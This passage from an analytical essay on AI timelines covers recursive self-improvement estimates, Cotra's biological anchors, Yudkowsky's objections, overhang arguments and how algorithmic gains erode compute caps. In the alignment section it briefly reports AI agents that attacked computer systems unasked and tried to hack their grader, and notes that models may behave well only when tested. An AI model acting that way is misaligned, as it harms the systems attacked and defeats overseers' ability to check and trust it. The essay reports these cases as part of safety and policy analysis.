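as long as G is below 1. At G = 0.5 the total is 2, so progress is twice as fast as it would be without the loop. But it stays at that speed only while staff and chips keep growing as before. If they stopped growing, progress would slow down. At G = 1 or more the sum has no limit, and acceleration sustains itself.

Cunningham and colleagues' 9% is about 0.6 of the 15% they say is needed. That ratio would eventually make progress about two and a half times as fast. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration METR found, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to a G of about 0.4. Both estimates are rough, so 0.6 and 0.4 agree fairly well.

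The formula assumes that G is constant and has had time to take full effect. G has probably been rising at Anthropic, and the newest models have hardly had time to contribute to their successors, so the current G could be well above 0.4. thezvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That could be right, but it requires AI to keep taking over research at the recent pace, including the parts it is worst at.

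### Naam's case for a much weaker loop

In a guest essay on the blog Noahpinion, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. If he means strength in roughly the same sense, G is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop should be speeding up AI progress by only 11% to 25%. He still expects AI to improve very quickly and to become superhuman in fields where a computer can check the answers. But he doubts that self-improvement alone will lead to a sudden explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough.

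Part of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of how often its models finish research tasks without help. They succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks on which they succeeded 80% of the time would take a person about 15 minutes, and that length had not clearly increased by July 2026. On METR's standard coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had reached the same success rate on tasks that would take a person three hours. Naam extrapolates from ECI scores to estimate about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

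| Measure, at an 80% success rate | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own research tasks, January to July 2026 | about 15 minutes |
| METR's coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview | 3 hours |
| Extrapolation from ECI, GPT-6 Astra | about 11 hours |

He concludes that real research is at least ten times as hard as the tests suggest. A research project that takes weeks consists of hundreds of 15-minute tasks, and even if AI could do each one perfectly, someone would still have to decide what the tasks should be. If AI did each task correctly 86% of the time, a chain of ten would succeed only about 22% of the time unless someone corrected the mistakes. Anthropic's data seem to support him. In more than 90% of research tasks, its models either worked with people or led the work, but they completed none entirely alone.

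These are good reasons to think that AI can't yet do all the research, although the simple growth model assumes it can. They are weaker evidence of how much AI speeds up research that people supervise. An assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a researcher most of the day, and METR was told that Anthropic's speedup came mainly from this kind of help. Naam and METR also looked at different companies, and OpenAI's figures end in July, before Anthropic had finished training two of the three models METR examined.

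If Naam's range for G were right, METR's 1.9 would have to come mostly from something other than AI, or from an index that exaggerates progress. Either is possible, but METR saw the internal data and thought AI was the main cause. So Naam's estimate is probably too low for Anthropic in late 2026, though the company's loop may still be too weak to sustain itself.

The two accounts may also describe different abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might become extremely good at making training cheaper, because a computer can measure the result within hours, and improve much more slowly at work where answers are hard to judge. A forecaster would then need one date for research that a computer can check and a later one for most other jobs.

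## How forecasters have allowed for a cheap route

Most forecasters publish a single date for advanced AI, which depends on a judgement, often unstated, about whether somebody will find a method that needs much less computation before then. Ajeya Cotra gave a small, separate probability to the route that needs the least computation. Later modellers assumed that algorithms improve along a trend that steepens as AI takes over research. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought no calculation could predict the route developers would take.

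### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report forecast *transformative AI*, which she defined by its effect on the economy. She told Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that it would make economic growth about ten times as fast, so that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her report asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it.

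To answer this, she had to estimate how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020, and how quickly cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets would bring that amount within reach. Nobody knew the first number, so she took several guesses from biology, called them anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives these figures:

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
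|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to adulthood | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network (three versions) | The usual cost of training a model, scaled up to the size of a brain | 1e32 to 1e37 | 65% |
| Genome | The same, for a model with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 1e33 | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

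The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all these figures are far too low.

The three neural network versions differ in *effective horizon length*, Cotra's term for how long a model has to act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, while a program learning the video game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before the game is won or lost. If feedback takes 1,000 times as long to arrive, training takes about 1,000 times as much compute.

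For the lifetime anchor, Cotra took the 1e24 FLOP a brain performs up to adulthood and multiplied it by an inefficiency factor of about 1,000, which gives 1e27 FLOP. She then ruled out the lowest part of the range, which raised the median to about 1e28 FLOP.

### Why the cheapest anchor got only 5%

Cotra gave Filan two main reasons for giving the lifetime anchor less weight. AI models had always needed more practice than people to learn a task, so learning as efficiently as a child would require a real break with existing methods. She also argued, loosely from efficient markets, that if a transformative model cost only $1 million to train, somebody would almost certainly have trained one already. She thought the absence of such a model was little evidence against a cost of $30 billion.

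The market argument is good evidence against a cheap method that people already know how to use, but much weaker evidence against one nobody has discovered. Byrnes points out in *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* that companies can't buy a training run for an algorithm that doesn't exist. If the brain does use an unknown algorithm that people can understand, he gives at least a 25% chance that training with it would eventually cost less than $10 million.

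The lifetime anchor could be right because existing methods need little more compute than a brain uses in childhood, or because somebody finds a new method that needs that little. Events since 2020 count against the first possibility. Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP to train in 2025. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year after 2020, the same result would have taken about 1e29 FLOP with 2020 methods, ten times the anchor's median. Yet Grok 4 did not make the economy double every two and a half years. This is almost no evidence about whether somebody will find such a new method.

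Cotra's model made little allowance for a shortcut elsewhere. Under the lifetime anchor, she assumed that algorithms could improve only about 100-fold by 2100. If they improved threefold each year, they would reach that limit in a little over four years. She also reserved 10% of her probability for the possibility that every anchor was too low, but none for the possibility that every anchor was too high.

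### What more weight does to the date

Giving the lifetime anchor more weight changes the chance of very early AI much more than it changes the median date. Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 47% before 2050. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the lifetime anchor by itself implied a 60% chance before 2030 and 90% before 2050. Raising its weight from 5% to 20%, and shrinking everything else in proportion, would then have these effects:

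| Weight on the lifetime anchor | Chance before 2030 | Chance before 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 47% |
| 20% | 16% | 54% |

The chance of an early arrival doubles, but the median moves by only a few years. Cotra found something similar when she gave all her anchors equal weight. The chance of transformative AI within 30 years hardly changed, but the chance within five or ten years was quite different. A reader who looks only at the median could therefore miss most of the disagreement about easy routes.

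Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, got a much larger shift, but most of it probably comes from changes that affect every anchor. He raised the lifetime anchor's weight to 10% and got a median of about 2036 instead of 2052. With 16%, he got 2032. He also assumed that a smaller model would be enough and that algorithms double in efficiency about every year and a half, where Cotra had assumed two to three and a half years.

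*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the medians from Cotra's conservative, central and aggressive assumptions as 2090, 2050 and 2040. In Cotra (2022), *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she moved to the aggressive end of that range, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Stein-Perlman (2022), *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, highlights her new median of 2040.

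She had decided that the first transformative models might not need an efficient way of learning. A model that automates most AI research could transform the world soon afterwards, even if it learns inefficiently, because its successors could fix that. This lowered the level of ability required and so brought her forecast date forward, but her view of undiscovered methods changed little.

### Yudkowsky's objection

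Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked the whole approach in an imaginary dialogue with earlier forecasters. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 1e13 operations per second, and predicted that supercomputers would match it by 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers did reach that speed by 2010, but there was still no human-level AI.

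Yudkowsky thinks the arrival date of advanced AI depends on three things: how much compute people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much compute they need given what they know. Forecasters can plot the first, but they can hardly measure the second and know almost nothing about the third. Adding anchors and widening the error bars doesn't help if every anchor estimates the compute needed for a method that nobody will end up using.

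He also thinks the resulting error has a predictable direction, because researchers keep looking for more efficient methods and rarely forget the ones they have. The most efficient method known today will therefore usually look inefficient later. If AGI arrived in 2040, he expected its makers to get there "via some route that you don't know how to take".

Cotra's model assumed that better algorithms would double efficiency every two to three years, but a smooth trend like this badly understates what a single important invention can do. Yudkowsky applied the assumption to the past and found it implied that someone using only methods from before the transformer could have matched GPT-2 with about twice the compute. He considered this absurd, and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a 77-fold advantage for the transformer in 2017 supports him.

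Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied on his blog Cold Takes that biological anchors are meant to bound the date, not pinpoint it. He argued that this century the world will probably go from having too little compute to run a brain-sized model to having as much as even quite conservative estimates require, and that AI will come earlier if somebody finds a better route before then.

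That is a reasonable defence of the anchors as a latest likely date, but accepting it means accepting most of Yudkowsky's point about the direction of the error. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky himself says that the estimate is more likely to be too late than too early, partly because he finds it hard to rule out some far more efficient method. He still kept his best guess close to Cotra's because he prefers to err on the side of caution when making such a surprising claim.

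Yudkowsky's objection is hard to score because it gives no date. His view allowed for AGI by 2025 with methods some researchers already knew, or by 2040 with methods nobody yet knew. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, treats this as a sound argument for expecting AI before 2050 and thinks the first possibility came true. Writing in February 2026, he saw no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had described.

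A new method can make training cheaper and still appear on a graph of algorithmic efficiency as part of the existing trend. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky gave *mixture of experts*, which divides a network into parts and uses only some of them at a time, as an example of the kind of idea that might do this. He said he didn't expect it to succeed. Leading developers have since adopted it widely, and Gundlach and colleagues credit it with about a twofold saving.

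### Many small ideas or a few large ones

Yudkowsky had argued about the same question with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, on Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson thought most innovation comes from many small improvements spread across an economy, and that no single team stays far ahead for long because competitors copy and buy each other's ideas. He also expected capable AI to need a huge amount of detailed knowledge that many groups would have to build up over time. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights about the design of minds mattered far more, and that a single project with those insights might improve its own AI and overtake the rest of the world very quickly.

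Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky made a forecast for 2026. Hanson's view suggests that many organisations would by now have AI of similar quality, and that they would be selling it throughout the economy long before it could do everything. Yudkowsky's view suggests that AI might look unimpressive until a small group found the missing pieces.

The industry looks more like Hanson's picture, since several large companies have comparable models, learn from each other's methods and need a vast supply chain of chips and data centres. But the models look more like Yudkowsky's picture. Developers trained one general design on a huge amount of text, and it learned to translate, program and prove theorems without their having to assemble thousands of specialised tools and hand-written stores of knowledge. A few large inventions also account for most of the gain in efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues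 measured.

The debate conflated the simplicity of the decisive ideas with the amount of resources needed to exploit them, and these have turned out to be separate. A few simple ideas can be decisive and still take enormous resources to exploit. The transformer gave no small team a lasting lead, because its inventors published it and its advantage grew with compute. A method that worked on one gaming PC would be much closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

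Hanson also made a numerical estimate, which has aged badly. In 2012 he described asking AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. They typically answered 5% to 10%. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Cotra told Filan that she distrusts extrapolations of this kind because people disagree too much about what to measure. One person notes that AI has automated a tiny fraction of jobs, and another that it can already see, hear and use language. Extrapolating from these two measures gives completely different dates.

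### How often technologies jump

A forecaster can count how often technologies have suddenly leapt ahead, rather than judge ideas. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts did this for 37 historical trends, including the height of buildings, the size of ships, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by 1 metre a year and then rose by 100 metres at once, the jump counted as about 100 years of progress.

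They found ten events that clearly produced a jump of more than 100 years' worth of progress on at least one measure. One was the first nuclear weapons, which represented thousands of years' worth of progress in explosive power per kilogram. Another was the discovery in 1987 of a material that becomes superconducting at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. Several others, such as the steamship *Great Eastern*, owed more to somebody's willingness to build something very big than to a new principle.

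About a third of the trends contained a jump of this size. For an average trend, that is roughly one per thousand years, or a 2% chance in any 20-year period. AI Impacts warned that this rate is probably too high for technology in general, since it had often chosen trends because somebody suspected a jump in them.

Besides selection, there are two other problems with applying the figure to AI. Researchers measure AI in hundreds of ways, so a jump on some test is almost certain, while a jump in general ability may be much rarer. A rate per year also ignores how much research is done each year. If AI research now covers in a year what used to take ten, a 2% chance per 20 years could become a 2% chance every two years. The study is good evidence that jumps equal to a century of progress occasionally happen, but forecasters can't use it to tell whether the chance of a shortcut in the next decade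 is 1% or 10%.

Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs are rare in profitable fields, but he lists some exceptions in his 2025 essay: wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. People could have put wheels on suitcases much earlier, but few people were working on suitcases, and a better one didn't change the world. Bitcoin combined techniques that cryptographers had known for years, but it took several more years to become valuable.

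The nuclear case is the closest to what Byrnes fears. Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction in 1933, chemists in Berlin found the evidence for fission in December 1938, and the United States exploded a bomb in July 1945. That is very fast for such a large change. But hundreds of physicists understood the possibility by 1939, so the bomb surprised specialists much less than it surprised the public. Building it also took one of the largest industrial projects in history.

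Christiano expects AI progress to be more continuous than that. In 2018 he defined slow takeoff as world output doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A shortcut that took AI from modest usefulness to far beyond human ability within months would break this pattern. Neither kind of doubling has happened yet, so the prediction remains open.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one smaller question on which they differed. In early 2022 Christiano gave about an 8% chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Neither forecaster had thought this likely, and it favours Yudkowsky by only about two to one. Both companies had a great deal of compute, so the result is better evidence of fast progress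 than of a cheap route.

### Models in which AI speeds up research

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model by letting AI contribute to its own development. In his version, AI that can do part of the world's work earns money, which pays for more chips and more research. AI also does a growing share of the research. The model represents better methods only as faster growth in algorithmic efficiency, and that growth always requires research. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

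*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a more detailed scenario with much faster progress. In early 2027 a leading company uses thousands of copies of its own AI to automate programming. The copies help it find two new methods, one that lets a model think without putting its reasoning into words and one that lets it learn more efficiently from its own best work. Both are specific breakthroughs, but AI-assisted research produces them more or less on schedule. In the scenario, no outsider finds a cheaper route before the large companies do.

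The two forecasters later gave somewhat different dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, they calculated that if the rest of the scenario ran as late as its first year had, takeoff would last from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was then 2029, with about one more year to superintelligence, and Lifland's was the early 2030s, with about two more years.

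A simpler method is to extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that this length doubles every 170 days. At that rate, AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about four years, when automation might speed up AI research substantially. A new AI technique affects this kind of forecast only if it changes the trend in task length.

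Reasoning training did change the trend in AI progress. Epoch AI compared several ways of fitting a curve to recent progress, and on three of four measures the best fit was a separate straight line for reasoning models. These models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A forecaster who knew only the earlier trend would have missed both the jump and the faster improvement, though one who waited a year could have measured the new rate.

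The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It comes from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for it, so its difference from the other three may be due to chance. But the three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, so the acceleration may be narrower than it looks.

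### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers rarely include direct questions about shortcuts. AI Impacts' 2023 survey collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, the corresponding date was about 2060. When respondents were asked instead about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date was 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing. Because the date moves by almost 70 years with the wording, it is weak evidence about the chance of an undiscovered method.

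The survey also described the argument for an intelligence explosion. If AI does nearly all research, the feedback might make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, roughly half of those who answered gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct, though many people regard the idea as fringe. The question was conditional on AI already doing the research, so a respondent could agree with the argument whether human-level AI turns out to be cheap or extremely expensive.

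### The forecasts in December 2026

No forecast of transformative AI has reached its predicted date, so these forecasters can so far be scored only on their predictions of intermediate steps.

| Forecast | How a cheaper method enters | What it expected | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 5% on the lifetime anchor, otherwise a slow trend | Effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year | It grew about 10.7-fold a year up to 2025 |
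| Yudkowsky, 2021 | As a route nobody can foresee | A different approach, unless AGI comes very soon | Scaled-up neural networks kept improving |
| AI 2027, 2025 | AI researchers find it | 80% success on 11-hour coding tasks by July 2026 | About 11 hours by September, extrapolated from test scores |
| Redwood Research, 2025 | Only by bending the trend | Task length doubles every 170 days | It doubled about twice as fast up to April 2026 |

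The growth rates in the first row come from a report card by John Crox, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes. Cotra and Davidson had both expected about 3.6-fold growth a year. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of about 600, while 10.7-fold growth a year compounds to about 140,000.

On a logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of the error came from algorithms. The two forecasters had expected them to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's estimate was 200%. The rest of the error came from physical compute, partly because companies ran their training for longer. Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, then assumed even slower progress for transformative AI. She said at the time that she had spent less effort on this number than on any other major part of the model.

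This difference in growth rates moves the date by about ten years. GPT-3 took roughly 1e23 FLOP to train in 2020, and the middle version of the neural network anchor requires 3e34. At 3.6-fold growth a year, developers would reach that level in about 21 years, and at 10.7-fold in about 11. Cotra's model also slowed the growth of spending after 2025, which helped push her median out to 2050. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

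Companies made most of their progress by training the same general kind of network on far more chips, with methods that improved faster than Cotra had assumed, so an easy shortcut doesn't explain this error. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, even the estimate for algorithms includes some of the effect of scale. Reasoning training is the nearest thing to a shortcut in these years. If it was equivalent to ten times the compute, as Ho and Berg estimated, it brought progress forward by about one year at the 10.7-fold annual rate, which is much too little to move a forecast from 2050 to 2030.

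AI-assisted research explains little of the error before late 2025, because AI systems were not yet speeding up research much. It matters more for forecasts made since then. The Redwood calculation implies that in August 2025 AI could do tasks of about 26 minutes with 80% reliability. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could do three-hour tasks in METR's tests, nearly three doublings in eight months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* drops an earlier expectation that progress would be slower in 2026 than in 2025 and predicts that it will be faster, partly because more useful AI speeds up AI research. METR's later findings at Anthropic fit this. If AI caused 80% of the extra progress METR measured there, it added about nine months' worth of progress in a year.

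AI 2027 came closest on coding tests. If Naam's extrapolation for GPT-6 Astra is right, the scenario's figure for July was at most a couple of months early. But the task length it forecast was 44 times what OpenAI's models managed on the company's own research tasks, although those aren't directly comparable with coding tests. The scenario depends on AI that can do research, and it has been much less accurate about research than about coding tests.

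Some forecasts look too early. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the probability of this at about 6%. A few months before that date, Anthropic's models were not yet completing any of the company's research tasks entirely on their own.

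## If a cheap route opens before alignment is solved

For safety, when powerful AI arrives may matter less than whether alignment methods are ready by then. If somebody finds a cheap route to very powerful AI before anyone knows how to align it, many people could build systems that nobody can control.

Today's alignment methods are not good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

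### Alignment work that has to happen in order

Extra staff speed up some research, but other research can't start until earlier results are in. Suppose alignment takes five rounds of work. In each round, researchers spend three months devising a method, then two months training a model with it and observing its behaviour. Each round starts from what went wrong in the last, so the five rounds take 25 months. Ten times as many researchers could try more methods per round, but they would still need five rounds, and they would finish only two if takeoff lasted a year.

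Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think alignment needs a lot of this sequential work. On the book's website, *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* argues that nobody is close to knowing how to train AI that reliably cares about what its developers want, and that training more models as early as possible doesn't solve that problem.

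Researchers also need models capable enough to be useful to study. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying them to prepare for later risks would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models are much better subjects, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

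A shortcut could make much of that work obsolete. If somebody discovers a learning algorithm as different from language models as Byrnes expects, lessons from language models may not apply to it, and nobody will have been able to study the new system in advance. Alignment work would then be most useful just after the discovery, but a sudden takeoff would leave no time for it.

The main hope is that more capable AI will do much of the work itself. In the example, AI that devised methods ten times as fast would cut the programme from 25 months to 11.5. If a faster training method also cut the time for training and watching each model from two months to a week, all five rounds would take about 80 days. But rivals could use the same method to build more capable systems just as quickly, and a week may be too short to reveal a fault that appears only after months of use.

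There is some evidence for this hope. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, lists automated misalignment scores for Anthropic's recent models. Lower scores are better, and the scores fall as the models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. However, models have also become more aware of being tested, so some of the improvement may only reflect good behaviour during tests.

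OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is less hopeful. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he writes that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years, and that AI could produce an avalanche of basic advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment too, but probably not enough to make the full acceleration safe. That seems likely, because a computer can quickly measure whether a training method is more efficient, but nobody has an equally good test of whether a model is aligned or only behaves well when people are watching.

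### The argument that delay is dangerous

If alignment needs time, slowing AI down seems an obvious answer. Opponents reply that a delay would only make the eventual jump larger. Their argument has four premises:

1. Chips and better algorithms go on accumulating during a delay.
2. When the delay ends, developers can quickly turn them into more capable AI.
3. The delay will end suddenly, or somebody will evade it.
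4. The faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a version of this argument in 2023 to justify moving fast. He reasoned that if the most advanced AI always uses a large share of the world's computing power, nobody can suddenly start thousands of copies of it on idle chips.

Altman later rushed to build far more computing hardware, which *If Anyone Builds It* takes as a sign that the argument was an excuse. The argument may still be right, but the build-out weakens its premise that chips accumulate whatever AI developers do. AI companies now order the most useful chips themselves, so racing ahead increases the supply, and a long pause would probably slow its growth. Keeping the chips busy offers little protection, because their owners could switch them to a better program almost at once. Anyone who fears a shortcut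 therefore has a reason to want fewer data centres.

Researchers can keep improving algorithms while large training runs are on hold. At the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found, algorithms would be nine times as efficient by the end of a two-year pause, even if nobody made another chip.

One of the main questions in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* is whether developers could use the stored gains quickly. Suppose training runs have been growing fivefold a year, and developers then stop increasing their size for two years. If developers can catch up completely, the next run will be 25 times as large as the last. If they can only resume the old growth rate, they will remain two years behind, with no sudden jump in the size of runs.

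AI Impacts expects AI progress to catch up only partially after a pause. Developers learn from each training run, so a company would do better on a 1e28 FLOP run if it had done a 1e27 FLOP run a year earlier. AI progress also brings in revenue, investors, skilled staff and user data, all of which help with the next model. A pause interrupts both the learning and these other gains, which makes complete catch-up less likely.

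This reasoning works less well for a shortcut. A company that needs a data centre 25 times as large has to solve many engineering problems first. If a new algorithm needs less compute than the company already uses, it avoids most of those problems.

AI Impacts also asked whether other technologies provide examples of an overhang, and answered "No". That is some evidence against a jump, but a reader objected that AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper even if developers pause. Most other technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, so stopping the research leaves nothing to catch up on. The objection is weaker now that AI companies buy so many chips, though they would still have reasons to buy more if a pause stopped training but let them keep selling access to existing models.

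A delay need not end suddenly, though AI Impacts lists several ways it could: a law might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a rival country's breakthrough. Companies might also move abroad or train in secret. A ceiling that rises gradually, or one that lets a company proceed after passing a safety audit, would avoid the sudden release. So this premise is a better argument for designing limits carefully than for having none.

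The last premise is a comparison, and people who accept the earlier premises can still disagree about how it comes out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that an overhang is harmful overall only if the faster progress later does more harm than the extra sequential time did good. AI Impacts thinks time is most valuable near the end, when researchers have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones will look like. A pause in 2023 that led to a jump in capabilities in 2027 could therefore have done more harm than good. A pause in 2027 would add time when researchers can use it, provided the pause doesn't end in a jump.

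Another objection, from Yudkowsky and Soares, is that racing ahead doesn't guarantee gradual change, because intelligence probably has thresholds. The step from chimpanzees to humans was gradual by human standards but very fast by evolutionary ones, and other animals had no time to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might be just intelligent enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and soon there could be a thousand AIs that think thousands of times faster than people. They think AI could become much more energy-efficient, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb.

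They add that even if developers use every available chip to train the first very powerful AI, those chips can run copies of it as soon as training ends.

The point about training is convincing because it follows from simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence. The point about a threshold is more speculative, for the reasons Christiano gave when discussing chimpanzees. Even if both are right, a pause could still enlarge the overhang. But together they remove much of the supposed benefit of racing, because developers who never pause could face a sudden jump anyway.

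### How a shortcut erodes a compute cap

The simplest way to slow AI down is to limit the compute anyone may use for a training run. Inspectors can count chips, and only a few companies make the best ones, but a fixed limit gets weaker every year.

Suppose a treaty sets the cap at 1e26 FLOP and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After five years, a run at the cap could achieve what would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. To keep capability constant, the treaty would have to divide the cap by three every year. The last column shows how many H100 chips a developer would need to reach the lowered cap in 100 days, if the chips run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

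| Years after the treaty | Effective compute under a fixed cap | Cap that keeps it constant | H100s needed to reach that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1e26 | 1e26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3e26 | 3.3e25 | 9,600 |
| 3 | 2.7e27 | 3.7e24 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 2.4e28 | 4.1e23 | 120 |

Inspectors have to watch a small number of very large data centres at the start, but anyone with 120 chips after five years. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, as one estimate covering all stages of training suggests, the cap would have to fall to 1e21 FLOP. One RTX 4090 gaming card at peak speed could perform that much computation in under five months.

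Compute thresholds have already begun to miss advanced models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and some had taken far less. Some of these models advanced the state of the art. By comparison, Grok 4 had taken about 5e26 FLOP in 2025. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said that the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident because their threshold was 1e26 FLOP. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers begin at 1e25 FLOP.

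The disclosure surprised people who had counted on monitoring compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) mentions a proposal called Plan A, under which developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If leading models need so little compute, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to use the published algorithms. Forum user Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's figure covers most of its models, not all of them, and that the largest ones probably used more.

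A cap on training compute would not restrict an algorithm that needs only a gaming PC. Byrnes guessed that training a brain-like AI would take about 2e22 FLOP, which is 5,000 times less than a cap of 1e26 FLOP. Even if the cap fell threefold every year, it would take almost eight years to get that low.

### Falling caps, limits on research and secrecy

A falling cap at least deals with steady progress, but the regulator has to know how fast algorithms are improving, and estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. AI will keep getting more capable if the regulator lowers the cap too slowly, and lowering it too fast will stop harmless work.

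Inspectors would also have to cover many more places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards, because the supply chain is narrow and secret data centres may be hard to find. It would exclude ordinary chips, and perhaps very small data centres, to keep the task manageable. But a determined government could spread a training run across many sites of about 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites too.

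One of their more promising ideas is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal connections but only a slow link to the outside. The link could carry the text a finished model writes, but not the much larger flow of data a big training run needs. This would work well against today's methods but would be useless against Byrnes's algorithm, since a single group of 128 H100s could perform 2e22 FLOP in less than five days.

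Limits on algorithm research are the only remedy that could stop somebody from finding the shortcut. Larsen and colleagues want these limits alongside limits on training. If companies are barred from training stronger models but can keep improving their methods, they will accumulate unused discoveries. Somebody could steal or leak these, or a company could use them all at once when the rules change.

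Restricting research that could open such a route would do a lot of harm, because much of the same research makes harmless uses of AI and alignment experiments cheaper. Enforcement would also be intrusive. Barnett's catalogue suggests that eight H100s would have been enough to develop half of past innovations, and some ideas need no computing at first. A government could plausibly restrict pre-training research at five large companies, whose staff and chips it can find, but policing every university and hobbyist would take surveillance that few democracies would accept.

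Secrecy is much easier to impose. But it keeps outsiders from checking claims about a company's progress, as with METR's redacted report, and it also keeps alignment researchers elsewhere from studying the method.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. Perfect secrecy might therefore add about seven months to the American lead. The gain would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers also learn from the outputs of American models, which a company can't hide while it sells access to those models.

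Secrets also leak through spies, blog posts and conversations at parties. A short algorithm would be especially hard to keep secret, because an employee could remember it. And secrecy would not stop another group from discovering the same method independently.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

These arguments became much less theoretical in autumn 2026. In his essay of September 12, Amodei called on companies to slow the improvement of their models without stopping it. His plan has three parts:

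- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

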